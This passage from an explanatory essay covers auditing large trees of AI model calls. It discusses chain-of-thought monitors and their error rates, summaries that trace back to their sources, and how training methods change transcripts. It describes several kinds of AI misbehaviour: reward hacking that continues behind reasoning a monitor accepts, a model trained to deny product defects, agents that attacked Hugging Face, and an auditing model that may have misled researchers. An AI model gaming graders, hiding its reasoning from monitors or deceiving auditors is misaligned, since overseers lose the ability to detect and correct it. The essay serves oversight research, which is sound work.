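Current scanners may not reach 90 per cent detection with 1 per cent false alarms either. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that read chains of thought for 11 kinds of behaviour. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of other cases it did not flag. The imaginary scanner above would score 0.89. Their own monitor, OwlSight, averaged 0.70 when given a specific description of what to look for, with scores ranging from 0.18 for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) to 0.97 for deliberately performing badly.

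That measure treats missed cases and false alarms alike, which doesn't suit a search for one bad call. A scanner with 70 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false alarms scores 0.70, and so does one with 84 per cent detection and 16 per cent false alarms. In the large tree, the first scanner raises about 1,100 false flags and the second about 178,000. If a reviewer reads 500 flagged calls at random, the chance that the bad call is among them is 31 per cent with the first scanner and 0.24 per cent with the second.

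Even when people know that a run failed, models often can't find the mistake that caused it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent.

### Ranking flags and adding a scanner

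A scanner can return a score instead of a yes or no, so that reviewers can start with the most suspicious calls. For example, the scores of sound and bad calls might follow similar bell curves, with the curve for bad calls centred on a higher value. If one threshold catches 90 per cent of bad calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones, a reviewer using a stricter threshold that flags only 500 calls would read the bad call about 61 per cent of the time, instead of 4 per cent.

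Real scores may not spread out so neatly. Dubois and colleagues warn that models' scores sometimes cluster at particular values, such as the ends of the scale. If the bad call is one of 5,000 that all receive the top score, ranking can't separate it from the rest, and reviewing 500 of them gives a 10 per cent chance of including the bad one.

A second scanner can recheck the flagged calls. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it, about 111 false flags remain. The reviewer can read them all in just over nine hours, and will find the bad call 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

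Independence matters a great deal here. Kohli's nine models, described earlier, had an average error correlation of 0.39. If the two scanners' false alarms were correlated to that degree, about 4,400 would survive:

| What the reviewer reads | Chance of reading the bad call |
|---|---|
| 500 random calls | 0.045% |
| 500 random flags from one scanner | 4% |
| The 500 calls with the highest scores, if scores follow bell curves | 61% |
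| All calls flagged by two scanners with independent errors | 81% |
| 500 random calls flagged by two scanners whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 | 10% |

A keyword search or a rule in ordinary code may therefore complement a language model better than a second language model would, even if it is less accurate alone. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several kinds of detection methods in parallel and reviewing the cases where their results differ.

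Grouping false alarms is useful because they often share a cause. Suppose 6,000 of the flags come from calls that correctly use calendar days for a deadline that the lease exempts from its definition. A reviewer who reads ten of these can see what went wrong, correct the criterion and run the scanner again. Dismissing the group would be quicker but riskier, because the bad call might be among the 5,990 that nobody read.

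### Summaries that lead back to the source

Flags point to particular calls, but a reviewer may also want to know what the whole tree did. A model can summarize it, but the reviewer then needs a way to check the summary.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the book. This was an early example of a summary that readers can trace back through the smaller summaries it was built from. People could judge the model's work quickly without having read the whole book. The results matched human-written summaries for only about 5 per cent of books, though that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

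The tree structure still helps readers check the final summary. A reader who doubts a sentence can look for its basis one level down, and continue until they reach the original passage. In a tree with ten branches at each node and six levels, this means reading at most sixty short texts. But readers can trace only what a summary includes, so if a low-level summary drops clause 31, no sentence higher up will lead them to it.

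A model can also check a summary by splitting it into claims and comparing each one with the source, as George and Stuhlmüller did in *Factored Verification* (2023). Each summary answered a question using the abstracts of eight scientific papers. When models revised their summaries in response to the critiques, the checker detected fewer hallucinations (unsupported statements) for every model tested, though it still found many. This drop may overstate the improvement, because a model may learn from a critique how to satisfy the checker without correcting errors that the checker misses.

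*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent successor that covers the work of whole teams of agents. The software, built on Inspect Scout, divides a long run into phases, labels each one, and places the labels on a timeline beside token counts and sub-agent activity. Each label links to the part of the transcript it came from. The researchers tried it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The main agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and their work accounted for 89 per cent of the run's 13 million tokens. The timeline showed plenty of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses, a gap that a reader of the finished paper might not notice.

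One of Transect's built-in scanners labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. In the lease tree, such a scanner would describe call 1a as a search of pages 1–200 even if the call had stopped reading at page 61. A reviewer therefore has to open the call to learn how it arrived at the subanswer.

### Who checks the scanner

A scanner that reads 1,111,111 calls produces a verdict on each, and any of these verdicts may be wrong. If another model checks them, someone has to check that model too.

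METR ran into this regress in the summer of 2026, when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large nested trees of sub-agents, so the audit created another large set of transcripts, along with well over a thousand pages of analysis.

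The researchers struggled to spot-check this analysis because they couldn't interpret short extracts without a lot of context. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review, so they could make its behaviour look better than it was. METR could not rule out that Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, had misled the researchers on purpose. METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

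One remedy is to scan with a weaker model that people understand better. A small model is cheaper to test thoroughly and less likely to be capable of subtle deception. Dubois and colleagues note that graders sometimes favor their own outputs or those of similar models, so it also helps to choose a model unlike the one that wrote the transcript. A small model may still scan well. OwlSight, which has only 4 billion parameters and special training, scored slightly higher on average than the best of four general-purpose models when the question was specific (0.70 against 0.68), and clearly higher when the question was broad (0.67 against 0.55). But it scored poorly on reward hacking, a serious weakness that the average hides, and a small model may not be able to follow the reasoning in a difficult call.

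Another approach is to ask the scanner for verdicts that are easier to check than the original work. If the scanner flags call 3 for counting calendar days, it can quote the subtraction and the definition on page 3. Code can confirm that both quotations are genuine, and a person can see in a minute whether they conflict. This works well for flags, but when the scanner judges a call sound, it has no such passage to quote. In the earlier example, the scanner clears about 1.1 million calls, and one time in ten the bad call is among them.

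METR's researchers checked how much of the agents' activity their dataset covered. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A person can confirm each match without trusting an agent's account of what the message meant.

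People can also check a random sample of verdicts. The sample should include calls the scanner cleared, because reviewing only the flagged ones can't show what it missed. Transect partly automates this check by letting a second model reread classifications that had low confidence or little agreement, plus some chosen at random. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between models shows only that a label is repeatable. Showing that the label is correct requires comparing it with something better, usually an expert's judgement.

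The auditor can also test a scanner by planting known errors, as with human reviewers. A scanner can process thousands of them, far more than a person could, so the test gives a fairly precise detection rate for the kinds of error the auditor planted.

These checks assume that people keep reading the original material, which they are doing less. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an OpenAI researcher who says there is "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read a model's output. They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer review comments per line. They propose auditing people's understanding. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, and those responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that work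 would stop until they could. For a tree, the auditor would ask the person who approved an answer to explain which calls it depends on and why those calls are right. The auditor would still have to know enough about the tree to recognise a bad explanation.

### Judged importance and measured importance

Even a scanner that doesn't find errors could be useful if it picked out the calls that matter most to the root's answer, so that people could concentrate on those. This would work only if a model can identify those calls from the text.

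Du and colleagues tested this with the reruns of mathematical reasoning described earlier. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 1.8 per cent of steps did. They then had other models rate each step from the text alone. The best model did better than chance, but scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

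Training models on the measured effects helped, though unevenly. The researchers looked at the 0.5 per cent of steps that each trained model ranked highest on held-out questions. For the stronger models, 55 to 60 per cent of those steps were consequential when the reasoning had led to a wrong answer, close to the maximum the measurements allowed. Only 8 to 16 per cent were consequential when it had led to a right answer. Part of the difference may be because wrong answers often appeared suddenly in the last step, which gave the models an easy clue.

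An auditor rarely knows whether the root's answer is right, and so can't tell which of these success rates applies. The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. Calls in a tree may also be easier to rate than steps in a chain of thought, because the log records which parent received each subanswer. Even so, these results are a reason to measure influence with the intervention tests described earlier, at least for a sample of calls, before relying on a model's ranking. If the model ranks call 3 above call 1 but replacing call 3's subanswer never changes the root's answer, as happened with root B, the ranking reflects how the tree appears in the transcript rather than call 3's influence.

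### Incidents and growing logs

Some audits begin only after something has gone wrong, and investigators then have to work with whatever the log contains. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) covers such investigations, along with testing before release and monitoring during use. It draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken without intervention.

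The study identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Tests before release become less informative when models recognise them and behave differently. Hidden computation may replace readable reasoning, and memories may be stored in formats that people can't read instead of as text. Anything that makes AI monitors less effective also matters, because AI systems now do much of the reading. Taylor and the other researchers recommend that developers keep the logs needed to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Speaking only for himself, Taylor lists logging, reproducibility and incident response among the neglected areas of oversight, and suggests studying which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

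METR's investigation shows how hard that standard can be to meet. Most of its transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them given limited time and computing power. The researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. In a decomposition tree, the numbered requests described earlier would preserve the order of the calls, and recording a time with each entry would add almost no work during the run.

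UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. A scanner's detection rate is one such property. If a developer replaces the model that runs the tree and the number of flags halves, the new model may be making fewer errors, or it may be making errors that the scanner doesn't recognise. Planting a fresh set of errors in the new model's style would help the auditor tell which.

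## How training changes the transcript

Replacing the model behind a tree changes how every call computes its answer, even if the questions and answers look the same. Iterated amplification replaces the model in every round. It trains a new model to directly give the answer that a person and several copies of the old model worked out together, a step called distillation.

### One call in place of a subtree

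Suppose the first model, X₀, can answer only leaf questions about leases, such as what notice period clause 14 sets. In round one, a person receives questions like the one in call 2, about how much notice clause 14 and rider 3 together require. The person asks X₀ about the clause and the rider separately, learns that the clause sets sixty days and the rider adds thirty, and answers ninety days. After training on many such examples from other leases, the next model, X₁, answers call 2's question directly. It learns to answer the questions in calls 1 and 3 the same way.

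In round two, the person receives whole questions like the tenant's, sends three subquestions to X₁ and combines the subanswers. The next model, X₂, learns to give the final answer without asking any subquestions.

| Model in use | Calls for the tenant's question | What the messages show about the notice period |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 10 | Sixty days from clause 14, plus thirty from rider 3 |
| X₁ | 4 | Ninety days |
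| X₂ | 1 | Nothing |

With X₂, the record is a single line, "Yes, on 31 March 2027", plus any chain of thought. The training data doesn't contain a ten-call record either. Each example from round two contains four calls, so an auditor who doubts the "ninety days" in one of them has to go back to round one, whose examples may come from different leases. After ten rounds with three subquestions per question, one call replaces a tree of 88,573 calls, but each example in the last round still contains only four.

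The old transcripts show how the developer produced the training answers. Reviewers can use them to check whether people asked sensible subquestions and to estimate how many answers were wrong. But the transcripts don't show how X₂ computes its own answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that a model has to compress the process it imitates for amplification to compete with other training methods, so a successful X₂ probably uses a shorter process than the tree did.

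That route may be unsound. If 95 per cent of the riders in the training leases add thirty days, a model that never reads the rider's number will still match 95 per cent of the training answers that depend on it. An auditor can test for this by changing the rider and rerunning X₂. The auditor can also ask X₂ the old subquestions. If it answers that the lease requires ninety days' notice but still accepts eighty, its direct answer doesn't depend on the figure it reports. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because X₂ may have learned each one separately.

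Distillation can also preserve the tree if the model learns the steps instead of the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to act as the root of a recursive language model. They collected runs from a much larger model, filtered them, and used each of the root's turns as a separate training example. The small model learned to write code and launch subcalls, so its runs still leave a full log. However, the developer has to run the whole tree every time.

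### What each training signal rewards

The effect on the transcript depends on what the training rewards:

| Training signal | Subquestions it favors | Subanswers it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person's steps | Those the person would ask | Those the person would give |
| Rewarding the final answer | Any that help the root succeed | Any text that leads the parent to the right answer |
| Rewarding steps that reviewers approve | Those that look sensible to a reviewer | Those that look correct to a reviewer |
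| Rewarding reasoning that a monitor likes | Those that raise no suspicion | Those whose reasoning raises no suspicion |

Imitation does not directly reward a model for answering yes rather than no. Christiano still expected to combine it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that succeed. Copying an expert exactly can be harder than doing the expert's task, and an approximate copy may lose what made the original work. A robot that almost reproduces the movements for picking up a glass may not pick it up. Similarly, a model could learn to write three sensible subquestions about a lease and still omit the most important one.

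Imitation also preserves the weaknesses of the demonstrations. Christiano pointed out that a person can "decompose" a task by asking for several attempts at the whole task and choosing the best. A model that copied this would leave a faithful transcript, but it would show only a choice among finished answers, without the reasoning behind them.

Even imitation can distort subanswers, because the model has to predict the answers of a person who also consults it. *An overview of 11 proposals* warns that a model that considers the later effects of its subanswers might make them simpler and less useful so that the person is easier to predict. Training the model to consider only its current answer would remove this incentive.

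Rewarding only the final answer does not directly reward accurate messages. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* calls systems trained this way outcome-based, as opposed to the process-based systems Ought favors. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program made of three neural networks. The three are trained together to maximize reward, so the network that looks like a model of the game need not represent the game in a way anyone can interpret. Ought says that training networks together this way "messes with the meaning of the components", but expects developers to face constant pressure to do it because it nearly always improves whatever they measure.

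Evan Hubinger, who wrote the overview of 11 proposals, considered rewarding a model for how well a person performs with its help. This could make the model's answers clearer, because the person has to understand them, or it could teach the model to trick the person. In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger suggested combining imitation with a reward for winning debates. Each debater would be a person helped by the model, and the record would include a trace of how each argument came about. If every debate ended after one argument, the method would be ordinary imitative amplification.

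A commenter objected that when a person acts on a model's advice, that person's behavior changes what the reward trains the model to recommend. Suppose a model advises someone who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. For that person to play each move equally often, the model has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. The same could happen in a lease tree. If the root wrongly subtracts the rider's thirty days from any notice period it receives, it will get the correct figure of ninety days when a subcall reports 120. Rewarding the root's success would then favor a false subanswer.

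Process supervision is meant to prevent this by judging each step on its own merits. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that the idea was later called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ought argues that process supervision suits tasks such as long-range forecasting, where the outcome comes too late to train on, and that it leaves no outcome measure for a model to game.

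But a model can game approval too. *An overview of 11 proposals* warns that rewarding approval gives a model a direct incentive to fool the person who approves. Ought's own judges often failed to notice missing evidence, so rewarding their approval could favor persuasive quotations over complete answers. Using a model to approve steps is cheaper than paying people, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that these learned judges can be biased and gamed. Checking final answers is more reliable if the checker is sound, but it doesn't identify which steps helped.

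Outcome rewards can still improve a model's judgement of steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work also got better at finding its first mistake. Their accuracy at this rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on records of agents' work. These gains were smaller than those in mathematics, partly because agents often fail by omitting something, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find. A missing subquestion in a tree is hard to find for the same reason.

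### Rewarding reasoning that a monitor likes

Baker et al. (2025) found that monitors were better at detecting reward hacking by coding agents when they could read the agents' reasoning. As *Monitorability Is Trainable* recounts, they also found that training a model against a monitor, such as by penalizing reasoning that looks suspicious, can teach the model to keep misbehaving while its reasoning reveals less.

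*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on coding, mathematics, and translating theorems into a formal language. Each task had a flawed automatic grader, so a model could earn full marks without doing the work properly. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, and a monitor of similar size read their reasoning.

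On the mathematics and theorem tasks, the models' reasoning became misleading even when the reward depended only on the grader's verdict. The models wrote what looked like genuine work and then gave an answer that exploited the grader. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the monitor's verdicts less accurate on all three tasks. On the coding task, cheating declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned with reasoning that the monitor accepted.

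A third mix of rewards added one for mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning tells a reader about the answer beyond what the prompt already does. For a prompt x, the model writes n pieces of reasoning, z₁ to zₙ, each with an answer. Before an adjustment for length, the reward for reasoning zᵢ and its answer oᵢ is

ln P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln[(1/n) Σ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

Suppose call 3a gives the answer "2 December" with probability 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, but with an average probability of 0.3 across all n pieces. The reward is ln(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If the call were equally likely to give that answer after every piece, the reward would be zero, even if its reasoning were honest.

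This reward eliminated cheating on the coding task, prevented it from emerging in mathematics, and reduced it on the theorem task. Another model then rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Rewards during training | Coding | Mathematics | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Grader and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Grader, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

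Ratings for how easy the reasoning was to follow were above 3.9 in every case, so readers could not use clarity to spot problems. On two of the tasks, training against the monitor raised completeness ratings while making the monitor less accurate, so those ratings could mislead as well.

### Repairing a model's reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the same idea to repair models after other training has damaged their reasoning. It concentrates the reward on the least informative reasoning and penalizes the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different answers. This penalty discourages the model from giving old words a private meaning. The method uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would miss.

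In one experiment, the researchers started with a coding model that had learned to cheat without alerting its monitor. They compared their method with simply rewarding longer reasoning:

| Model | Cheated | Solved the problem | Share of cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
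| Monitorability training | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The two repaired models wrote reasoning of about the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference. Most of the improvement came from the model reasoning towards a proper solution instead of cheating. The monitor missed nearly two-thirds of the cases in which the model still cheated.

A second model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and hide its reasons. Repair reduced its denials from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent of cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5 per cent before repair. A third model had learned to write shorter reasoning to save computation. On a set of hard science questions, repair recovered 56.3 per cent of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2 per cent of the savings. The paper leaves open whether these gains survive further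 training.

Improved monitoring scores need careful interpretation, because a model may give the answer suggested by a hint when it would have given that answer anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculate what a monitor's score says about the cases that the hint really caused. Let p₁ be how often the model gives the suggested answer with the hint, p₀ how often it does so without it, and T the share of the suggested answers given with the hint for which the monitor detects the hint's influence. If R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, the monitor's true detection rate lies between

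max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) and min(1, T / R)

If p₁ is 80 per cent, p₀ is 40 per cent and T is 60 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. Fu and colleagues used three methods to train models to describe how hints and other additions to a prompt affected them. Scores based on each bound generally improved, but they sometimes moved in opposite directions. In one test, the upper-bound score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6.22.

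### Where the findings conflict

A model's reasoning can become less informative even when developers don't train against a monitor, although one could conclude otherwise from Baker et al. Results from Anwar and colleagues show this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also cites a finding by Hadida et al. (2026) that supervising only a model's outputs can obscure its reasoning, even on tasks outside the training.

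Differences in set-up may explain the conflict. Baker et al. studied agents in coding environments, while Anwar et al. used small models on tasks with simple shortcuts. A model can take such a shortcut without working it out in writing, so rewarding the answer does not encourage it to mention the shortcut. In METR's tests, models rarely hid their use of complicated clues, which suggests that harder forms of cheating would leave more evidence.

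Penalizing suspicious reasoning encourages a model to leave things out, whereas the mutual-information reward used in monitorability training encourages reasoning that helps predict the answer. This difference helps explain why monitorability training can succeed despite the advice not to train on reasoning. The mutual-information reward looks more promising for decomposition trees, though the experiments tested it only on separate chains of thought.

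A developer can also influence a model's reasoning without rewarding it directly. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, repeated fixes may select for reasoning that the monitor doesn't catch. The same could happen if a company trained several models for its lease trees and always kept the one the monitor flagged least.

### Training a whole tree together

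When one model runs every call, a developer can train the whole tree at once and score every call by the root's answer. Suppose the tenant's question runs four times and the root is right twice. Each right run scores +1 relative to the average, and each wrong run scores −1. In one right run, call 3a misread the date, but the root ignored the misreading. In one wrong run, call 2a correctly reported sixty days, but call 2 added the rider's thirty days wrongly. Training on these shared scores makes the misreading more likely and the correct report less likely.

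In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in teams that search the web for hard-to-find facts. A main agent sends subquestions to sub-agents, which return reports. Another model labeled each report helpful, harmful or neutral, using the correct answer and the sub-agent's evidence. The researchers' method prevented helpful reports from losing credit when the team failed and harmful ones from gaining it when the team succeeded. It would set both misplaced scores in the example above to zero.

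| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| All agents, adjusted credit | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Shared credit made the reports worse by this measure, and adjusted credit made them better. The same judge model guided the adjusted training and rated the reports afterwards, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's biases. The study also didn't measure how each report affected the final answer.

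*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained deeper trees of calls. In a crafting game where software could check each subtask, rewarding every call for the root's result led to success on 79 per cent of test tasks. Rewarding each call for its own task raised this to 89 per cent. In a separate test, parent calls earned a bonus for each subtask their subcalls solved. They began launching many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and the success rate eventually collapsed. An auditor of that system would have found many correct steps that contributed nothing. A bonus based on the share of subtasks solved avoided this problem.

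Most subquestions have no automatic checker. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), each parent writes weighted criteria for a good subanswer before the subcall runs. These criteria could also help an auditor, because they record the standard the parent set before it saw the result. To train the model to write criteria, the researchers used outside checks to grade several attempts at each subtask, then rewarded criteria that ranked the successes above the failures. They didn't use the root's reward because the same model writes the criteria and does the subtasks, so it could learn to inflate its scores without doing better work.

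If the root succeeds, their method also gives each delegation credit for the share of the tree's leaves below it. In the lease tree, call 3 has two of the six leaves, so delegating to it earns a third of the credit. If call 3 split its question into four leaves instead of two, its share would rise to half. This might encourage needless splitting, much as the bonus for each solved subtask did.

Joint training can also change what messages mean. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found that agents trained to write natural language could drift away from it when trained on a task reward. Rewards for grammatical English and for messages that matched an image reduced the drift. In a simple game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), ordinary joint training raised the agents' success rate above the accuracy of their messages,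 so they sometimes succeeded with wrong messages. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes more generally that readable communication isn't automatically stable when training rewards agents' joint performance. Besides these visible errors, training could produce the hidden signals described earlier.

The evidence about trees of current models is still indirect. Wu and colleagues measured whether reports were useful, and Gandhi and colleagues measured success, but neither study tested whether messages kept their ordinary meaning. The single-call experiments suggest that developers should not reward calls for passing the scanner that auditors will later use. The mutual-information reward might help keep parents dependent on their subanswers, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* predicts that it will require a lot of compute for agents that work in many steps, because it compares many alternative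 continuations.

A stored copy of the model from before joint training could help an auditor detect changes in what the messages mean. Suppose call 2 has learned to return "Sixty days" when the lease requires ninety, and the new root has learned to add thirty. If a tenant gives seventy-five days' notice, the new root correctly answers that this is too short, but the old root, given the same messages, answers that it is enough. The disagreement gives the auditor a reason to compare the sixty days with the lease, even though the new system gave the right answer.
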